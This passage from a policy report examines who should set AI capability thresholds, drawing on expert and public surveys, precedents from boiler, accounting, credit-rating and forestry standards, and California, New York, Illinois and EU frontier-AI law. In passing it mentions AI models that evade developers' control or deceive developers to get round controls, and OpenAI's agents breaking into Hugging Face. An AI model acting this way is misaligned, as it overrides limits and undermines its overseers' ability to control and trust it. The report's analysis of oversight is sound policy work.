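That leaves hypothetical consent, the claim that people would accept the threshold if they understood it. A developer could make a serious case for this, but would have to say how much risk the threshold allows and why that is reasonable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such statements in December 2025, scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had set its tolerance.

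Almost every company scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10%, for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums, neither of which involves the public. These scores measure what the companies wrote down, so a company could have consulted people without mentioning it. But an undisclosed consultation can't show that the public accepts a developer's threshold. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company that doesn't state a risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders then have trouble seeing what that level is.

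### What experts and the public say they want

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who should set thresholds. The researchers, from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with about 125 people answering each of these:

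| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders, including affected people, should set them | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should give input | 1.43 |
| The people most affected should give input | 1.04 |
| The public should give input | 0.66 |

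The statement that companies alone should set thresholds got less support than any other in the survey, so the experts clearly reject the present arrangement. But they also wanted input from the public less than from any of the other five groups listed. Some respondents worried that the public knows too little about the technology to contribute much.

Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation on an OECD website for about two months, which drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. The organisers advertised the consultation by email, on LinkedIn and in a blog post, and participants had to log in to answer open questions about computing power and other possible thresholds. Eight participants stressed public consultation and twelve stressed expert assessment. The responses are useful as a collection of arguments, but they provide almost no evidence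 of what the wider public thinks.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

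The figure of 4,000 in Noetel's title is less reliable than the survey answers. It implies about 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI, compared with about 150 from aviation. The AI estimate depends on forecasts of catastrophes that have never happened, whereas the aviation figure comes from counting accidents.

Americans also want more control over releases. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 people in June, found that 80% would let federal officials stop a company from releasing a system "found to pose a risk". When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the company, and 35% chose neither. But every capable model poses some risk, and the question about stopping a release doesn't specify how much is too much.

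Wording can also change poll results substantially. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it. People also want things that may conflict. Gallup found that only 9% of Americans would prioritize the speed of AI development over rules on safety and data security, but 79% thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries.

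These polls are good evidence that most people don't want companies to decide alone, but much weaker evidence for any particular threshold. Someone can sensibly refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe without knowing whether a model that solves 57 hacking exercises poses that risk. It would make more sense to ask the public how much risk it would accept and let experts work out which capabilities would create more than that, although release decisions would then depend heavily on the experts' estimates.

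A citizens' assembly could ask the question more carefully. Its organisers choose people by lot, let them question experts for several days and then ask for recommendations. In early 2024 a panel of 60 Belgians chosen this way discussed the European Union's policy on AI. Developers have consulted the public too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on the results. Neither project set a capability threshold, but Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can use rules chosen by the public.

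Even an informed majority could be wrong, or could accept a risk that falls mostly on others. American voters, for example, can't accept a risk on behalf of a hospital in Nairobi. Taebi argues in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that studies of what people accept can't capture everything that matters morally about a technology, especially when its risks cross borders or reach later generations.

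### Pressure without a vote

Public opinion can affect a release even when it has no legal force. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators.

Customers have the most direct influence, but they would need to leave in large numbers. If Heron earns $5 million a day, a 30-day delay costs its developer $150 million. Losing 2% of customers for a year over an early release would cost only $36.5 million. More than 8% would have to leave before waiting became cheaper. Worry alone doesn't seem to drive people away. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it.

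Staff can press a company because they are harder to replace than customers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Investors can also press a company. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board by arguing that the company's strategy was bad for shareholders. That argument would work against an early release of Heron only if the harm to the town was likely to cost shareholders money.

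Elections could give the public more influence, but few people base their vote on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly favours strong regulation but ranks AI low among its concerns. A senator who ignores what 80% of voters want on AI may therefore lose very few of their votes. On such low-priority issues, elites and institutions influence policy more than a popular mandate does.

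All these groups also need to know there is something to object to. The public may never learn Heron's score of 57, and it can't try a model before release. Claude Mythos Preview went only to a vetted group, so most people had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners said it could do. Giving everyone access would have defeated the purpose of the restriction. Staff can see more, but a company may forbid them to publish what they know.

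The harm may be hard to see even after a release. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives a rule of thumb that studies of disease can reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is about 10% or more. Crime figures are at least as noisy. If Heron raised the number of successful ransomware attacks in a country from 1,000 a year to 1,050, fifty more organisations would be attacked, and none could tell that Heron was the reason.

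## How did private standards become binding in other industries?

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Such an explosion is obvious, whereas a small rise in ransomware attacks may go unnoticed. Ten years later American engineers published a safety code for building boilers, and almost every state eventually made it law. Accountants, credit rating agencies and forest certifiers have also set private standards that others made a condition of doing business.

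| Standard | Who set it | Whose adoption was decisive | What a company lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler code, 1915 | A committee of the engineers' society | State governments | Permission to run the boiler |
| Accounting standards, from 1939 | A series of private boards | The securities regulator | Access to public investors |
| Credit ratings, in federal securities rules from 1975 | Rating agencies | Financial regulators | Easy sales to regulated investors |
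| Forest certification, from 1993 | A council of environmental, social and business groups | Large retailers | Those retailers' orders |

### The boiler code

Insurers set standards for American boilers long before most states did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold policies that included regular inspections. Fitch explains in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916) that inspection took up about half of all premium income. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. Insurers had good reason to inspect carefully because they would have to pay for an explosion, whereas the outside evaluators who test AI models have no such stake in the result.

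But insurers could impose rules only on their customers. Most locomotive boilers were uninsured, and they had a terrible safety record. Fitch thought their explosions began to fall only after the federal railway regulator took control of their design and inspection.

After the Brockton disaster, a manager at Hartford said he had found no carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover", according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). If he was right, more careful inspection would not have saved the factory, and manufacturers needed to change how they built boilers. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, despite manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". A five-man state board published the detailed rules in 1908.

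The state government therefore acted before the national code existed. Other states wrote different rules, and a manufacturer that sold across the country had to satisfy all of them. Brennan (2019), in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 official stamps.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began work on a common code in 1911. According to ASME, its president, who proposed the code, also ran a boiler company, and a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee. Manufacturers who had disliked regulation now had a reason to want one rule instead of many. Some still opposed it. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade who protested in 1914 against "propaganda for state control of boiler design".

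The code, published in 1915, had no legal force until states and cities adopted it. In 1919 a group of chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. According to the National Board, one of its founders called it "the enforcement body" of the code committee. By ASME's count, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have now adopted parts of the code by law.

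Insurers kept a role under these laws. In Massachusetts, either a state inspector or an insurer's inspector may examine a boiler. If the insurer reports that the boiler conforms to the rules and is safe, the state issues a certificate stating the maximum pressure at which the owner may run it (*Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 146 § 25*).

It is hard to say how many lives the code saved, because boilers were getting safer anyway. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* examines an earlier case, the steamboats that Congress began to regulate in 1838. Their boilers had been growing safer per person-mile from the start. The 1838 law had no dramatic initial effect, but a second law in 1852 did. The first law ordered inspections but set no standard for what a boiler must withstand, while the second set a pressure test and created a corps of expert inspectors. That difference probably explains much of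 the result, and it is a reason to agree on a test before making AI evaluations compulsory.

### A reply on official letterhead

The worst known abuse of the boiler code occurred without any change to its text. In 1971 a new company, Hydrolevel, won a major customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel's device had a time delay so bubbles and surges would not trigger it needlessly.

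*Standards and anti-competitive behavior* (Hoke, 2011) describes what happened next. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, an executive at Hartford, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who replied that such devices gave "no positive assurance" of safety. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply, on ASME letterhead, to potential customers. ASME later issued a correction, but Hydrolevel went bankrupt.

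ASME argued that it was not responsible for what its volunteers had done without permission. It lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Soc'y of Mech. Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel* (1982) and faced a judgment of $4.5 million. The case's syllabus describes ASME's codes as "only advisory" but economically powerful, partly because so many laws referred to them. The Court thought holding ASME liable would encourage it to supervise its committees.

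Two people with a stake in the outcome could do this even though their committee was supposed to balance many interests. At Anthropic, by comparison, a company officer interprets the safety framework where it is unclear.

### How a private text becomes law

Legislatures and agencies usually adopt a long technical standard through incorporation by reference. They name the standard in a law or regulation instead of copying it out. A US federal agency does it in four steps:

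1. A private body publishes a dated edition of its standard.
2. An agency that already has power over the subject proposes a rule requiring people to comply with that edition, and invites comments.
3. The Office of the Federal Register checks that the people affected can reasonably obtain the text, and approves the reference.
4. The agency publishes the final rule. The standard now has the same legal force as if the agency had printed every page of it.

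Anyone who breaches the standard then breaches the regulation and faces the usual penalties. If the private body issues a new edition, federal law stays the same until the agency amends its rule.

States and provinces have more choice, since they can require a fixed edition of a standard or adopt updates automatically. The National Board lists their boiler laws in entries that officials last reviewed in 2021 and 2022. Alabama required the 2017 edition of the ASME code, and Alaska required the 2013 edition. Alberta automatically adopted changes to the code as soon as ASME published them. Alabama used both methods, because it also required the "current" edition of a separate inspection code.

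Lawmakers who adopt a dated text know what they are adopting, but the text gets old. Alaska's text was nine years old when the state reviewed its entry. Automatic adoption keeps the law up to date by letting a private committee change it. Suppose a state required AI developers to follow an industry body's hacking threshold, and the body then raised that threshold from 60 exercises to 70. The legal limit would stay at 60 under dated adoption until officials acted, but under automatic adoption it would rise to 70 at once, even if officials thought the change was reckless.

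American courts have been wary of giving private parties that much power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else, objecting that Congress had given power over businesses to their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices but a government commission decided them. A private body's rules are on safer legal ground if an official can reject them. Alberta did not automatically accept ASME's interpretations of the code, so it withheld a power that would have worried Hydrolevel's owners.

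Critics also object that people may have to pay to read the law. A full set of the boiler code costs thousands of dollars. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for writing the standards. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), a federal appeals court sided with a man who had posted two Texas towns' building codes online, and held that a model code enters the public domain once it becomes law. In 2023 another appeals court held that it was fair use for a non-profit group to post standards that federal rules had incorporated.

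The objection can also apply to AI developers' safety frameworks, even though they are published free of charge, because a framework may depend on an unpublished test, as xAI's does. If a law incorporated such a framework, the public could read the pass mark but not the test questions.

### Accounting standards

American accounting rules got their first important backing from a stock exchange. After the 1929 crash, accountants and the New York Stock Exchange worked out some common principles, and the accountants published the correspondence in 1934. According to a paper held by the SEC Historical Society (1967), these recommendations carried far more weight than any earlier statement because the Exchange, six leading accounting firms and a body of company controllers supported them.

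Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the same year and gave it power to set accounting rules. The SEC has mostly left that work to private boards. *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (Zeff, 2021) traces three of them. The first operated from 1939 to 1959, the second operated until 1973, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has operated since then.

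The SEC's recognition made FASB's standards binding. In December 1973, the SEC announced that it would treat them as authoritative unless it decided otherwise. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file accounts with the SEC, so it can't simply choose different rules. In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set conditions for this recognition in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Most of the trustees who oversee the standard-setter must have had no ties to an accounting firm for at least two years. The board must be able to change its rules promptly by majority vote. Its money comes from a compulsory fee on companies that issue securities, so none of them can punish it by withholding a donation. In a policy statement, the SEC (2003) found that FASB met the conditions, but it kept its own power to set accounting rules and said it would continue to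 monitor the board.

These protections give FASB much more independence than any AI company's safety committee has. They still haven't kept politicians away.

The earliest big fight was over a tax credit for investment that Congress passed in 1962. FASB's predecessor wanted companies to spread the benefit over several years in their accounts, while many companies wanted to report it at once. The SEC allowed both, and the board gave in. In the 1990s FASB proposed that companies count the stock options they gave executives as an expense. Technology companies and senators attacked the idea, and FASB required only that companies disclose the cost. Arthur Levitt, who as SEC chairman had urged the board to back off, later called doing so "the biggest mistake I made" in the job, according to CFO. FASB finally required the expense in 2004.

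During the financial crisis, banks complained that they had to value mortgage securities at collapsed market prices. On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee warned the chairman of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) that Congress would write its own rule if the board did not act, the Los Angeles Times reported in *FASB relaxes accounting rules for banks on assets*. FASB proposed changes four days later and adopted them on 2 April.

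The banks had a reasonable argument, since a price from a panicked market may be a bad measure of what a security is worth, but three weeks was very little time to judge it. A government that makes a private standard binding also gains a way to change it, and will be most tempted to do so in an emergency. A national AI threshold could come under the same pressure if it blocked a model that the government wanted urgently.

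### Credit ratings

Moody's began rating railway bonds in 1909, as advice for investors. Bank regulators made some use of ratings in the 1930s, but ratings became much more important in 1975, when the SEC wrote them into its capital rules for brokers. A broker had to keep money in reserve in case its investments fell in value, and it could keep less for a bond that at least two "nationally recognized" agencies had rated highly. Other regulators copied the idea, and money-market funds had to buy highly rated securities or unrated ones of similar quality.

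With credit ratings, regulators adopted the future opinions of particular companies instead of a written standard. If a rating agency upgraded a bond, a broker's legal duty changed the same day without any official's approval.

The agencies had sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that issuers were paying for a "regulatory license" more than for information. A high rating let regulated investors buy a bond on easier terms, so it was valuable even if it was a poor guide to risk, and a lenient agency could still find customers.

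The credit rating agencies had decades of records on ordinary company bonds but little experience with complex mortgage securities. Their models underestimated how many borrowers would default if house prices fell across the country. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

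In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act ordered every federal agency to review its use of credit ratings and remove them from its rules (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 2B*). The SEC (2013) was still deleting references in December 2013. Regulators also struggled to find a replacement. A-Team Insight reported that an SEC commissioner, Luis Aguilar, was "troubled" by the proposed change to the broker rule because he saw no robust alternative. The SEC (2011) replaced the rating requirement for companies selling bonds through a short registration form with other tests, such as having issued at least $1 billion of similar securities in the past three years. That test is easy to check, but it measures how active a borrower is rather than how likely it is to repay.

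Ratings remain influential, because many investors' own rules still refer to them. Removing the legal mandate reduced their power without ending it.

### Forest certification

Forest certification gained authority without a legal mandate. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992, and the next year environmental groups, timber businesses and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes. Independent certifiers inspect a forest against the council's standard. Every company that later handles the wood, up to the one that labels the product, also needs a certificate.

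Forest owners could ignore the council's standards as long as their customers didn't ask for certified wood. In August 1999, after protests by the Rainforest Action Network, the American retailer Home Depot said it would stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and favor certified wood. Suppliers then had a commercial reason to get certified, whatever they thought of the council.

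Political scientists call such schemes "non-state market-driven" governance. Benjamin Cashore's *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002) examines how they gain authority to make rules and distinguishes three reasons companies may accept a scheme: it serves their interests, they think it right, or they have come to take it for granted. Cashore calls this acceptance legitimacy, in a sense close to Weber's. Retailers can give companies the first reason by offering orders or threatening to withdraw them. But as the Pacific Institute's *Literature Review on Voluntary* (2013) notes, each company in the supply chain decides for itself whether to comply, so a scheme that depends only on orders may lose its members when the orders stop.

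Timber companies could also turn to the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, a programme the American industry's trade association had started in the mid-1990s. It did not require outside audits at first, but later added them and became formally independent. Competition from the council's label probably helped to improve the programme, but producers could still avoid the council's stricter label wherever buyers would accept either. AI developers could likewise avoid a stricter standard if hospitals and banks asked for a certificate without specifying who must issue it.

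*Multi-Interest Self-Governance through Global Product Certification Programs*, which focuses on forestry, suggests that certification programmes have had surprisingly large effects on how companies operate. Their effect on the world's forests is less certain. Most certified forests are in Europe and North America, where management was often fairly good already, while most tropical deforestation is caused by farmers clearing land. A farmer who burns a forest to graze cattle sells no timber, so a retailer such as Home Depot can't pressure him by refusing to buy uncertified wood. Similarly, a developer that gives its model away has no hospital contract to lose if it ignores a standard.

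Private schemes also have to do more than governments to justify their authority. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (2015) notes the puzzle that non-state environmental schemes face "far more stringent" democratic demands than state-led ones, despite their limited scope. The council's three chambers are one response to those demands.

### What AI lacks

In all four cases, someone other than the standard's author controlled something that companies needed. State inspectors could shut down a boiler, the SEC could reject a company's accounts, and Home Depot could buy its timber elsewhere. An AI threshold could become binding in any of these ways, and the government might not have to write it.

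But boilers were much easier to regulate than AI models are. An inspector could fill a boiler with cold water, raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit, and see whether it leaked. People also knew how often boilers failed. ASME counts more than 2,000 explosions in its first decade, or over 200 a year, and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. That is roughly one explosion a year for every 500 boilers. If explosions were independent, a yearly total of 200 would vary by chance by about 14 (the square root of 200), so people could have seen within a year or two if a code had halved the number. Without such figures for AI, a threshold could be far too high for years before anyone noticed.

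These standards also differed from AI frameworks in who wrote them. Manufacturers had plenty of influence over the boiler code, but they shared the committee with users, insurers and government inspectors, and no single company wrote the code. The American timber programme is closer to an AI safety framework, but it was still the work of a whole industry. An AI developer with its own threshold already has the position that McDonnell & Miller had to scheme for. Laws that refer to company frameworks, as California's does, therefore rely on a more self-interested author than boiler laws did.

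The speed of change in AI makes it harder to choose between dated and automatic adoption. A boiler built to a nine-year-old code may be safe, but nine years is longer than OpenAI has been making GPT models, and Anthropic's framework has rarely gone a year without a change. A law that named one version of a company's framework could be out of date within months, while a law that adopted each new version automatically would let the company rewrite its own legal duties.

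A state can also withdraw its approval if an inspector later finds a crack in a boiler, and the owner then has to shut the boiler down. A regulator could similarly order a developer to stop selling access to a model that runs on the developer's servers. But if the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may already have copies, and withdrawing approval will not get them back. Nuclear plants and high-security laboratories may be better precedents for such irreversible decisions, because governments require approval before the dangerous work begins.

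## What changes when the law holds a company to its own threshold?

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Developers may revise their frameworks later, and the law in effect adopts each new version automatically. A developer that departs from the version in force faces a penalty. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union also lets companies set their own thresholds, but its regulator can reject more of what they write.

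In 2024, Heron's developer would have broken at most a public promise by releasing the model above the company's own threshold, but today it could also be violating a statute.

### What a framework must contain

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ in about 116 days.

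The act requires a framework only from "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model as capable as Astra without publishing any threshold. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

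The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. These include defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, applying safeguards in response to the results, and reviewing those safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Others include outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the response to incidents.

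The company chooses the level of each threshold, how to test for it and what happens when a model crosses it. The act doesn't require the company to hold back a model above the threshold. A framework could satisfy the act by describing how the company's leaders review the evidence before a release, even if it lets them accept whatever risk remains.

The act does define a catastrophic risk, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

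A criminal who directed Heron through every step of an attack on a water system would be overseeing it, so that last condition might exclude the attack from the definition. OpenAI's High threshold covers this kind of help, which makes the company's own rule broader than the legal minimum.

### Amend first, publish later

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or the justification. OpenAI's promise to publish changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* within 30 days therefore matches the legal minimum in California. Anthropic's same-day publication of version 3.0 would also have satisfied the rule if it had applied.

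A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version, so it might use a new rule before anyone outside has seen it. Suppose Heron solves 64 hacking exercises and its developer's published threshold is 60. The board raises the threshold to 70 on 1 March, and the company releases Heron on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March.

The developer would say it followed the framework in force on the day of the release. California's attorney general could answer that the act requires a company to follow a published framework, and that on 2 March the only published mark was 60. The developer would also have had to publish a report on Heron by the day of the release, summarizing its risk assessment and the steps it took under the framework. If that report implied that Heron had passed the old test, it could be misleading. No court has yet decided how these provisions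 fit together.

### What the state can do about a breach

The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The act has no rule for counting violations. If Heron stayed on sale for 30 days without the promised safeguards, a judge might find one violation or 30.

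Members of the public can't bring these cases, and the act doesn't expressly give anyone the power to stop a release. The attorney general might seek a court order under California's general law against unlawful business practices, but that would be a new use of that law.

A company has a defence if it made a false statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence applies only to statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might escape a penalty for claiming to have followed it but still be liable for not following it.

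The attorney general first has to learn of the breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The act does protect employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. A company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies.

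Developers will not have to report many incidents. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the events the act counts as one involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, in the best-known AI accident of the year, nobody was reported hurt. OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in unless the agents had also deceived the company in the way the act describes.

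### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went further than California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the legislature passed the act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed the amendment containing those changes in March 2026.

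The original text forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the company had written. The amendment removed this standard. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

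New York's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), mostly repeats California's, with a few useful differences. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which gives the state some basis for rejecting a framework that merely promises appropriate safeguards. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and may require companies to send it their frameworks. A company also needs the office's agreement to follow an alternative schedule for its reports on internal use.

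New York does forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The ban does not depend on how dangerous the model is. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. If Heron brings in $5 million a day, each day's penalty would equal less than 20 seconds of those earnings.

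Illinois followed in early July 2026 and was the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

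The audit partly answers ARI's objection. An auditor could discover that Heron scored 64 against a mark of 60 even if no employee complained. But the audit is annual, so the discovery could come many months after the release, and the auditor doesn't have to approve the threshold itself.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
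| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

All three states use the same limits for computing power and revenue. In each, a threat of death or serious injury shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours. Only California's duty is in force for now.

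### The European route

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, starts from a duty to control risk. The provider of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

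A company can show that it is meeting the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

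Signatories write a safety framework, as in California, but the Code is stricter about what goes into it. The main steps are:

1. For each systemic risk it identifies, the company defines risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the company can define another criterion.
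2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that is a sound way to decide.
3. It applies the criteria to the model with a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, and it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model if necessary.

Under the Code, then, a company may not release a model that fails the company's own criterion. The safety margin could change how Heron is classified, because its score of 57 was uncertain by about ten points. If the company applied a ten-point margin, lowering its mark from 60 to 50, it would have to treat Heron as having reached the tier. However, the company chooses the size of the margin, as well as the tiers and the test.

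The Commission can question those choices. The AI Act itself imposes the duty to mitigate systemic risk, so a company that faithfully followed a lax framework could still be in breach. The Code also requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office their full framework, and any update, within five working days of adopting it. They must give the office a report on each model, normally before release.

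Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to mitigate the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

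Before requiring any measures, the Commission may also open a dialogue with a company. If the company offers to mitigate a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by formal decision. The company could not then release itself by amending its framework, so this power meets Hobbes's objection more fully than SB 53 does.

Applied to Heron, the two systems differ most when the company sets a lax threshold:

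| What Heron's developer does | California | EU, if the developer signed the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a framework with no thresholds | Violation | The Commission can object that the framework lacks tiers or other criteria |
| Sets the mark at 95 and releases at 57 | Probably no violation | The Commission can find the safeguards inadequate |
| Releases above its mark, against its own rule | Violation, with a money penalty | The Code bars the release, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
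| Raises its mark just before release | It must publish the text and reasons within 30 days | It must send the text to the AI Office within five working days, and the Commission can challenge it |

### A million dollars or 1.2 billion euros

The maximum fines are very different. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the European limit as €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million.

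For a developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the European maximum fine of 3% would be €1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which the company would take in about every 13 minutes if a dollar and a euro were worth the same. At that exchange rate, the attorney general would have to prove 1,200 violations, each deserving the maximum, to match the European fine.

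If releasing Heron early earned this company $60 million, it would still be $59 million ahead after paying California's maximum fine for one violation. A one-in-twenty chance of the full European fine would cancel the expected gain. Both fines are upper limits, though, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. A small fine can also hurt a company by more than the amount it pays, since a finding that it broke its own safety rule might alarm its staff, customers and insurers.

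### The enforcement record so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High for cyber capability. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had not implemented safeguards against misalignment that its *Preparedness Framework* required for such a model. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

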